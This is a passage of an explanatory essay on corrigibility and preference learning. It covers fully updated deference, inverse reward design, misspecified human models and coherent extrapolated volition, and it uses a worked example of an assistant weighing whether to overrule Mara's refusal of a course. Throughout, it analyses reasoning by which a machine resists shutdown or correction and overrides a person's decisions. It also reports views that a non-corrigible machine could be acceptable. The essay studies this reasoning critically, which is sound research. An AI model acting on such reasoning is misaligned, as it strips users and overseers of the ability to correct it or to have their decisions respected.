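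Low uncertainty isn't strictly what ends deference, either. The essay *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that a machine can be very unsure of what people want and still act as though it had a fixed objective, if it doesn't expect any future observation to change its beliefs. It then simply maximizes the average over all the possibilities. What sustains caution is the amount it expects to learn, which the essay defines as

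expected information gain = E[KL(beliefs after m more steps ‖ beliefs now)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a 5% error rate, Mara's answer carries about 0.62 bits of information for the assistant at a confidence of 0.7, and about 0.04 bits at 0.99. (One bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss.) But if the assistant took her answers for pure noise, it would enrol her at 0.7 as well.

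### Fully updated deference

So far the assistant has overruled Mara only after growing confident. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers a powerful machine whose programmers can shut it down. He argues that the trouble starts earlier, while the machine is still unsure.

The machine begins with three candidates for the true utility function, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of 1/3. No outcome scores well on all three. The machine believes that people know roughly which candidate is right and would pursue something close to it if left to themselves. It starts to optimize U₁ and sees the programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of 1/2 each.

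It could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, look for the best compromise between U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave matters to people. It does best to shut down if

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where c is the outcome of its best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were the true function. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that the machine could score 100 if it knew the right function, that its best compromise scores 50 on either one, and that people would score 60 on whichever is right. Shutting down then wins by 60 to 50, even though people are much less capable than the machine.

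Yudkowsky grants this hopeful version for the sake of argument. But the machine could instead avoid being shut down, gather evidence until it knows whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and then optimize that one. With the same numbers, this is worth close to 100. The value of information, which gave the robot in the off-switch game its reason to wait for a person's decision, here gives the machine a reason to stay switched on.

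Yudkowsky argues that the obvious repair, making the machine believe it can't find out which function is right, would also remove its reason to defer. The machine shuts down only because it expects people to act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is true, and if they do, it can learn the answer by watching them. If people would do something fairly good on both functions, a more capable machine can probably find a compromise that is better on both. And if nothing people do bears on the question, the machine has no reason to hand over to them.

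The machine can predict that it will settle on some function, though not which one, and that it can act on that function only if nobody has switched it off. It therefore has a reason to resist correction even before it has learned anything.

Mara's assistant can make the same calculation at 0.7, when it would still obey her. Letting her decide today is worth 7 − 13 × 0.05 = 6.35 on average. Suppose it expects that after watching her for another month, it would misjudge the course only 1% of the time. If the delay does no harm, waiting and then making the decision on its own is worth 7 − 13 × 0.01 = 6.87. The assistant would still benefit from hearing what she thinks today, but it does better if her answer isn't final.

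*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether a machine that cared about people's preferences would reason like this once someone had asked it to stop. Evading an order that expresses a preference is different from avoiding a shutdown nobody has requested, and such a machine is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying the order and evading it. That seems right, but the machine could care about obeying and still evade the order. At 0.99 confidence, Mara's assistant would keep overruling her unless it counted the defiance itself as a harm of more than 5.2.

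### Russell's answer

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley. Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. While the machine observes, it might be using scarce resources or blocking a train track. It can't be sure that people would allow this, so it should let them stop it. He also asked what the issue would be if observing were guaranteed to be harmless.

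This works if people never make mistakes about when to stop the machine, as the off-switch theorem assumes. If they do make mistakes, the machine has to weigh their errors against its own. Mara's assistant favoured its own judgment when her error rate was 5% and its own was 1%.

Russell also objected to the example used against him, in which a machine is sure that people want the universe filled with office supplies and is uncertain only about the colour and type. A machine could be that certain only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He also thinks that if the designers' assumptions exclude the true utility function but include one close enough to give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, people would probably still be far better off than they could make themselves unaided.

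Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that by then, any learning rule people currently know how to state would have settled on something so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. He didn't prove this in the exchange. Russell's 99.9% is no better supported, because Russell assumed a near miss and didn't explain how designers would achieve one.

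Russell compared learning preferences to computing a square root, where someone who can't write down the answer still makes progress by writing down an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress towards a machine that could safely be left to run things. But he objected that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that "still doesn't let you shut it down." The article identifies their crux as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell's position holds up unless that can happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

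### Should a well-informed machine still give way?

Some researchers accept that an assistant of this kind would eventually refuse to be switched off, and they don't mind. Parents who cared only about their toddler's good would not grant its angry wish that they were dead, and nobody thinks they would be failing the child. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly thinks that a machine with no other technical problems left would be "aligned but not corrigible", and that this would be fine. Its knowledge would not have to be perfect either, since a household robot that cleans fairly regularly is good enough even if it never discovers the ideal cleaning schedule.

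A patient machine would also have strong reasons to get the answer right before acting on it. If it had a billion years to shape the future, studying a single question for a thousand years would take only a millionth of that time. This would be worthwhile if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer would double the value of everything that followed. On this view, the machine would stop deferring to people only after an inquiry far more thorough than any they could carry out.

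The argument from patience is much weaker for an assistant with ordinary work to do. At a confidence of 0.7, Mara's assistant would gain 6 on average from finding out for certain whether the course is good. At 0.99, it would gain only 0.2 (a 1% chance of avoiding a loss of 20). If enrolment closes on Friday, or if asking Mara again would annoy her a little, the assistant has no reason to check further. The toddler comparison also has a gap. We are confident about the parents because we can judge for ourselves what is good for a toddler, but nobody could check a machine's judgment about adults in the same way.

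Another defence assumes that the machine gives some probability to people's true utility function. Suppose it refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people would under every utility function it still considers plausible. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad for people by their own standard. Otherwise, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable machines should make less often. The problem of fully updated deference then reduces to two others. Designers may give the machine starting assumptions that exclude the truth, and competition may favour machines that act effectively over those that track their own uncertainty accurately.

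This division of the problem is useful, but its account of mistakes is too simple. What counts as a mistake for the machine depends partly on the rule it uses to estimate preferences from evidence. If that rule is faulty, a more capable machine will apply the faulty rule more accurately.

A blunter reply is that a rational learner can't defer forever. If people keep changing their instructions for no good reason, any competent learner will eventually conclude that they are confused or aren't telling it the truth. A confident learner can still be corrected, because enough contrary evidence will always lower a Bayesian's confidence, provided it started with some doubt. If the assistant were 99.9999% sure of the course, five refusals from Mara would be enough to stop it, so long as it treated each one as a separate judgment with a 5% chance of error. After such an improbable run of refusals,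 a good learner should also consider whether it has overlooked some explanation.

The effect of the five refusals depends heavily on whether the assistant treats them as separate judgments. If it attributes them all to the same bad mood, they count as one, and one refusal makes almost no difference at that level of confidence. People want to be able to correct a machine partly in case its designers made a mistake, but further refusals can't be relied on to fix a mistake in how the machine interprets refusals.

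All of these defences still need the learning procedure to give the right answer once the machine has gathered all the evidence it ever will. Many researchers expect such a procedure to be very hard to find. They became interested in correctable machines because correction seemed to offer a way around this difficulty. If the procedure turned out to be wrong, people could stop the machine and try again. The argument from fully updated deference implies that uncertainty about preferences can't provide this safeguard, because the machine stops deferring once it has learned all it can from the procedure, whether or not what it learned is correct.

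The limit may be a long way off, though, and research on how people think might improve the learning procedures fast enough that, at each stage, people would be content to let machines act on their best current estimate. Uncertainty would then be a valuable stopgap. But someone would have to keep replacing old procedures with better ones, and Arbital extends the argument to this case. A machine that judges outcomes by its present learning rule will by default expect a different rule to lead to worse outcomes, so it has a reason to resist the replacement.

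### Good outcomes and human decisions

Much of this dispute comes from confusing two questions: whether the outcome is good if the machine's estimate is right, and whether people still decide. The toddler comparison is about the outcome, while Yudkowsky's remark about the perfect learning rule is about who decides. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that the two are logically independent. A machine can remain responsive to human intervention and still produce bad results, and it can produce good results on average without being responsive.

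The questions are connected in practice because nobody knows in advance whether the estimate is right. At a confidence of 0.99, enrolling Mara whatever she says is worth 9.7 on average, and letting her decide is worth about 9.4. If the assistant is well calibrated, then, her right to refuse lowers the average outcome by about 0.3. Suppose instead that the assistant is overconfident, and only 70% of the courses it rates at 0.99 are good. Enrolling her regardless is then worth 1, while letting her decide is worth 6.35. Her right to refuse now protects her from the assistant's mistake and raises the average outcome by 5.35. A designer who sees more than about a 5% chance that the assistant is this overconfident should make her refusal binding, even if the designer cares only about how things turn out for her.

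The assistant can't use the same reasoning to restrain itself, because its estimate of 0.99 already accounts for every doubt it has, including any suspicion that it is overconfident. The designer doubts the assistant's reasoning as a whole, including how it allows for its own errors.

Yudkowsky would like a machine to share that doubt. It would have to believe that people are trying to shut it down because its conclusions are wrong, and that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has accounted for their attempt. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. He offers the comparison as a direction for research and doesn't claim to have a solution.

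*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* is a little more hopeful that such a belief is possible. It is easy to construct a toy set of starting beliefs in which a machine never becomes confident about certain parts of its own reasoning. But a useful general-purpose machine would have to keep that doubt while becoming confident about most other things, and the essay concludes that building this into a realistic system would be an impressive achievement.

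## Who decides how behaviour is read as preference?

Mara's assistant has been using an error rate, most recently 5%, that she had no part in choosing. Someone has to choose a rate, because a refusal alone doesn't show whether she dislikes the course or has made a mistake. The assistant can infer what she wants from what she does only by using a human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Developers, not users, write the assistant's model, and they settle for a much simpler account.

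### The noisy-rationality model

Their usual choice is the noisy-rationality model, also called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person with preferences θ takes action a in situation s:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The parameter β measures how careless she is, as in the off-switch game, which used this formula for the special case of two options, one worth 0.

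This model assumes that people understand what their actions will lead to, that large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and that mistakes are random. But real mistakes are often biased in one direction. Suppose a driver misreads the same road sign every morning and takes the longer road. A robot using this model would infer that she prefers the longer road, and would become more confident every morning.

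Behaviour doesn't reveal β either, because the formula depends only on the ratio of rewards to β. If Mara picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, she may prefer tea slightly and choose carefully (tea is worth 1 more to her and β = 1), or prefer it strongly and choose carelessly (tea is worth 10 more and β = 10).

Milli and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless for a robot that uses maximum likelihood. A wrong β multiplies the robot's whole estimate of θ by the same number, which leaves the best action unchanged. The ambiguity matters for the theoretically optimal robot, which weighs a person's orders against its prior expectations, because β determines how much those orders count.

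### Written objectives as evidence

Even when a person states what she wants, a machine can treat the statement as behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the noisy-rationality model to the act of writing a reward function. The robot assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and wrote a reward that would work fairly well there.

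The reward for a route ξ is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights she meant, and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The chance that she writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

and Bayes' theorem turns this round to give the robot's belief about what she meant:

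P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior belief. Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every possible written reward look good. The meaning of β is reversed here, so a large β means a competent designer. In one version of the calculation, the robot behaves as though the designer had demonstrated β good routes instead of writing a reward. The robot's assumption about her skill therefore determines how much her written reward influences it.

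In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The map where the robot later works also has 5% lava, which Alice forgot about. A robot that takes her reward weights literally will drive through the lava if that route is shorter. Inverse reward design avoids this mistake. Because the training map had no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot treats Alice's preference about lava as unknown.

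Not knowing isn't enough to keep it out. Suppose the weight on lava might be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes average reward still takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible weights from its beliefs and choose the route that does best under the worst of them:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over w of w · φ(ξ)]

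The worst case for lava is −10, so the robot goes around it. In simulations, this worked reliably when the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw numbers describing each square of the map and no category for lava. The robot did worse when Alice's weights applied to the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. This made it harder for the robot to work out which reward on the raw numbers would match the behaviour her weights produced, and how uncertain to be about it.

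A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. "Worst" needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the designers set the value of the starting position to zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If they set the average value of its training behaviour to zero, it tends to repeat that behaviour. The second choice worked best in the paper's tests, probably because the training and test maps were so similar.

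This helps a designer who forgot something. But the written weights affect the robot's belief only through the behaviour they would produce in training. Suppose Alice wants a heatproof robot to collect samples from the lava, and deliberately gives lava a large positive weight. If the training map had no lava, that weight doesn't affect the robot's belief, and the robot still drives round the lava. It interprets her weights using a theory of how designers make mistakes, and it can't tell that she chose this one on purpose.

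An assistant can fill gaps in its designer's stated preferences by asking her questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but the training examples never make her think about overnight flights, so she leaves them out of the reward function. The assistant constructs two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight, and asks her which is better. Her answer supplies the missing preference. In simulations, asking small questions like this did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers.

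However, a program gave the answers, using the same noisy-rationality formula that the assistant used to interpret them. The simulations show that asking works when people's errors follow this formula, but real designers' errors may not.

### One act, opposite preferences

It is tempting to think that a machine could discover the right human model by watching people for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. If π is everything she would do in every situation, then

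p(R) = π

Suppose the machine knows the behaviour π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, for any π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, choose the planner that produces π regardless of R.

Their example comes from poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as though he has that pair, and Alice calls his bet.

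- She wants the money and judges from the cards that she is winning, so she calls.
- She wants Bob to win and judges from his confidence that he is winning, so she calls.

In this hand, the two things Mara might want are exact opposites. We can read all her behaviour in the same two ways. She may want certain things and pursue them fairly well, or she may want the opposite of all of them and be equally bad at getting it. Both accounts predict everything she will ever do.

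When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning an account of Mara into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the opposite is about as simple as the original. Some absurd accounts are even simpler. In one, she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.

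A sensible account has to contain much more detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, people offered different amounts for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of what those people really thought the chocolate was worth would have to include the size of the effect for chocolate, for wine and for everything else. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but leave it as a conjecture.)

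In most sciences the problem would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it to having two physical theories that always give the same predictions. No data will ever separate them, but anyone can use either one and get the right answer. For an assistant dealing with Mara, the choice of account matters because it determines whether the assistant should enrol her.

### What ordinary assumptions settle

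The main reply is that nobody reads other people this way. We judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point themselves. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what is reasonable to want or do. If developers could build a few of these assumptions into a machine, it might infer the rest from data.

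Language works in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because we assume she would have said "all" if she had meant it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled their robot on this kind of listener. A listener who assumes that people generally say what they mean has no reason to consider that Mara might love the course and always say the opposite.

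Developers can also observe how people behave on tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle to estimate drivers' skill, and proposes using such examples to train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Someone still has to label the examples. This is also easiest when everyone agrees on the goal, as with avoiding obstacles, but an assistant would most need help with the hardest cases, such as whether a particular woman should spend a year on a particular course.

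So the reply rules out the wild possibilities, which are most of them, but it doesn't settle whether a tired person's "no" is a mistake, because people disagree about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of choices between gambles in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. A developer who gives the assistant "ordinary" assumptions is adopting some people's judgments over others', and Mara may not share them.

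### When the model is wrong

Researchers use the word *misspecification* for an error in a machine's assumptions that more data will not correct. A common error of this kind is leaving out something people care about. Suppose a coffee machine scores drinks only by strength, with weak as −1, medium as 0 and strong as +1, and multiplies the score by a weight θ. Strong is best if θ is above 0, and weak is best if it is below 0. No value of θ makes medium the single best drink.

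Suppose a customer orders medium 99 times and strong once. The best estimate of θ is very slightly above 0, so the machine serves her strong coffee every time and treats the 99 medium orders as mistakes. With a second feature for how close a drink is to medium, it would have matched 99 of her 100 orders.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A robot whose model lacked some of the features a person cared about obeyed her less than it should have, and sometimes did worse for her than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed her more than one with the correct model, and still eventually did as well for her as possible. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so it is less likely to treat the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

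They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and calculates how often it would have followed an order after seeing only that one. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always have followed it. If the robot often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The coffee machine would fail this check with a customer who kept ordering medium. In the simulations, the check helped when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise.

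*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that a test of the robot's predictions would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test, but then always takes the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

Carey's main example is a game in which the machine infers θ correctly and still can't be stopped. The value of θ is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1. In 10% of machines, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 for either value of θ. A faulty machine therefore takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, and would have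 no reason to follow a shutdown command if one were added.

Half of the faulty machines meet a θ of 1, so 5% of all games end with a loss of 50. This takes 2.5 off the average, and no outcome is worth more than 2. Even if the person gives perfect orders and every sound machine follows them, the average is

0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 50) = −1.05

No way of giving orders has a positive expected value, and the person would do better to leave the machine in its box. Carey chose the numbers to produce this result. With the same payoffs, the game would be worth playing if fewer than about 6% of machines had the fault. But the off-switch argument was supposed to make a machine give way whenever people know better, and here it gives way only if the programmer made no serious mistake. (Carey's own remedy is to hard-code the shutdown.)

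Even small errors in the human model, not only gross ones such as a wrong sign, can lead to large errors about preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be as close as you like to what the model assumes, and the inferred preferences can still be wrong by a huge amount. The proof relies on an invented person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the machine happened to see, which is unlikely in real life.

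Their more hopeful theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. If this holds with strength c, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour

Better human models would then reliably allow smaller errors. Tests in simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, some using data from real players, supported this. Hong and colleagues admit that some natural-looking behaviour breaks the condition. They also assume that the right human model would identify θ uniquely, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The theorem limits only the error in θ, not the resulting harm, since in some environments a small error about preferences has large consequences.

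Other results suggest that the kind of error matters more than its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that inference went very badly when a simulated person was short-sighted but the machine's model assumed she was noisily rational. Modelling the right type of irrationality was often enough, even when the degree was wrong. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about how her actions lead to results. Both assumptions would matter for Mara, who is weighing a year of work against later benefits.

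Nearly all of this work assumes that the person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and studies people who are still finding out what they like. Mara is one of them, because she hasn't taken the course. If she refuses in spring, then sits in on a class and accepts in autumn, an assistant with a fixed model of her will treat one of the two answers as noise.

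The stakes also rise as the machine becomes more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a machine that maximizes a fixed reward function over outcomes, such as one that developers inferred from people's choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable machine of this kind tends to produce a catastrophe unless its designers have given it an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A less capable machine with the same reward function can be safe and useful. An assistant that keeps revising its estimate of what people want fits the description of a machine with a fixed reward function only once it stops expecting to learn more.

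### Protest as one more error

If the assistant's model of a person is wrong, that person is usually the first to know. Whether she can do anything about it depends on the assumptions built into the model about people who object.

The assistant began 99% sure that the course was right for Mara. After she refused, it was still about 84% sure and planned to enrol her. She now tells it that she meant what she said. The assistant has to compare how likely this protest would be if her refusal was a mistake with how likely it would be if it wasn't. It will drop the plan if its confidence falls below two thirds.

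| Assumption about protests | Chance of protest if she refused by mistake | Chance of protest if she meant it | Protests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each protest is a fresh judgment, wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 95% | 1 |
| People usually defend their mistakes | 90% | 95% | 18 |
| People defend mistakes as often as anything else | 95% | 95% | No number is enough |

People do defend their mistakes, so the lower rows are plausible, and a psychologist might well prefer them to the top one. But in the bottom row, nothing Mara says can correct the assistant. A commenter on the essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a lighter example, in which a machine is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, it concludes that she has a bias against admitting how plain her tastes are.

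Another commenter there argues that the trouble comes from a false model of how people go wrong, rather than from human irrationality itself. With an exact model, a machine could allow for people's mistakes, and things would mostly be fine. One of the essay's contributors agrees, and thinks nobody will ever remove every error from such a model without simulating whole human minds. She would rather have machines stay uncertain about which model of people is right.

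That would help Mara. If the assistant gives equal weight to the top two rows of the table, five protests are enough to stop it, compared with 18 under the second row alone. But the equal weights still have to come from somewhere, and if a developer had given the top row a weight of 1%, she would again have to protest 18 times.

The human model can even determine what counts as overruling a person. Armstrong and Mindermann want to distinguish a machine that serves people's preferences from one that manipulates them, for example by showing someone manipulative advertisements and then concluding from her purchases that she loves the product. They propose that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour scores badly on that function. They point out that, on this definition, a machine also overrides her if it fails to make her perfectly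 rational, and that they have not yet found a way to include self-determination. The definition also depends on how somebody reads her behaviour, because the reward function has to come from that reading. If the assistant has decided that Mara would love the course, then by this definition it overrides her by letting her stay at home.

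## What if the target is what people would want on reflection?

So far, Mara's assistant has been estimating what she wants and treating her mistakes as failed attempts to get it. But "what she wants" can mean several things, and designers have to choose which one the assistant should aim at. The table lists five possible targets, from the most literal to the most ambitious, for an assistant that has just heard Mara turn down the course.

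| Target | What the assistant asks | What it may discount |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What did she tell it to do? | Nothing |
| Intention | What did she mean? | Slips of wording, such as confusing two courses with similar names |
| Revealed preference | What do her choices as a whole suggest she wants? | Any one answer that doesn't fit the rest of her behaviour |
| Informed preference | What would she choose if she knew the facts? | Any choice that rests on ignorance or a false belief, however often she repeats it |
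| Idealized preference | What would she choose if she had also thought for longer, felt calmer and become more like the person she hopes to be? | Her present desires and values |

If the target is Mara's instruction or intention, she can end a disagreement by saying what she meant. If it is her revealed preference, her past choices can override what she says now, as when last month's "yes" cancelled today's "no". Informed and idealized preferences are what a hypothetical version of Mara would want, so her actual behaviour is only indirect evidence of them. Russell's definition of a preference, in which a person compares films of two possible lives, is already hypothetical in this way because nobody can watch such films.

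### Why designers idealize

A helper should sometimes look past what someone chooses. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, mentions a thirsty man who stops wanting the glass in front of him when he learns it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes her mind when she finds out he is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Each new desire seems better than the old one, apparently because of the information.

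People also go wrong when they have the facts. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a man about to buy a $10,000 grand piano who would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Another man is stuck under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He doesn't want to, but he would want himself to if he could step back and think calmly. A woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she keeps paying to swap her holiday tickets. An assistant that served her present preferences could never settle on a destination, because she would always prefer another one.

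Factual mistakes are the simplest to correct. Carlsmith also imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Telling him the truth helps him with what he already cared about, the happiness of a real animal. But for the man under the boulder, someone has to decide that his wish to live counts and his horror of the knife is the error, when both are his. Going from informed to idealized preferences mostly means making decisions like this one.

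### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed making idealized preferences the goal of an extremely powerful AI. He introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. His decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

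The machine needs a procedure for working out Fred's volition from what it knows about him. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic" and warns that using the term doesn't guarantee that the procedure is sound. Someone could also use the term for a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and read meaning into how its leaves waved.

The full procedure works out what a person would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had grown up further in the company of others. It also ignores any desire that he wouldn't want it to include. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The machine looks into his mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his plan would horrify him if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's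 volition.

He uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

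The complete proposal applies to humankind as a whole. It looks for wishes on which many people's extrapolations agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. (Combining people's wishes raises problems of its own.)

One stated aim of Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" is to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny." Yudkowsky argues that people's immediate decisions carry some weight in the extrapolation, but can be overridden if their future selves would be horrified by them. He expects people's decisions to conflict less with their volitions as they become wiser, until direct voting can take over. He regards this as better than handing the future to an external god, even a humane one. But until the switch to voting, people depend on the procedure to determine when they have become wise enough.

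Yudkowsky also proposes several safeguards. The machine needs strong agreement and a predictable result to bring something about, but much less to prevent something. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If an extrapolation is too unpredictable or contradictory, the machine leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

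In Yudkowsky's proposal, a "Last Judge" might also approve or reject the predicted outcome before the machine starts running for good. The programmers can stop the process too, but they mustn't adjust the result to their own taste.

Some of these safeguards are tentative. In the same document, Yudkowsky demotes the rule about strong agreement to an optional feature, because it could make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace. He isn't sure that a Last Judge will be necessary, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, since America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He also thinks the off switch must be temporary, with the programmers eventually making their last decision and the machine running without them.

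After that, people's protests matter only through the extrapolation. "If we scream, the rules change," Yudkowsky writes, and if people would predictably scream later, the rules change now. But he guesses that it would hurt people if the machine argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, and he suggests that silence might be a suitable response to someone who disagrees. He also denies that the extrapolation has any moral authority, so nobody has to change their opinions to match it, though the machine still acts on it.

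Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets. The proposal was never meant for ordinary assistants, such as one that books courses, but a developer could give one a similar target without any of the safeguards, and might do so just by changing an error rate.

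### A higher error rate for Mara

Suppose that before Mara answers, the assistant is 90% confident that the course is worth +10 to her rather than −20. She says no. If the assistant's target is her present preferences, it may assume that she answers wrongly 5% of the time. If the target is her idealized preferences, it will probably assume a higher rate, say 30%, because her idealized self would know things she doesn't.

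(The 90% refers to different things in the two cases: what she wants as she is now, and what she would want on reflection. Using the same number for both isolates the effect of the error rate.)

| Step | Present preferences, 5% error | Idealized preferences, 30% error |
|---|---|---|
| Course is good and she refuses | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 |
| Course is bad and she refuses | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07 |
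| She refuses | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Course is good, given that she refuses | 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.321 | 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.794 |
| Value of enrolling her anyway | ≈ −10.4 | ≈ +3.8 |

The assistant complies with Mara's refusal in the first case and overrides it in the second, even though she said the same thing both times and the assistant was equally confident beforehand. With these numbers, it stops complying once the assumed error rate rises above 2/11, or about 18%.

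A developer can try to check the 5% by having the assistant ask Mara again the next morning, when she is rested, and record how often she takes back an answer. Nobody can check the 30% this way, because the idealized Mara is never available to ask. Former students could provide some evidence by saying whether they were glad they took the course, but they aren't idealized and they aren't Mara. One developer might set the rate at 15% and another at 20%, and watching Mara would not show which was right. Her refusal would be effective at the first rate but not at the second.

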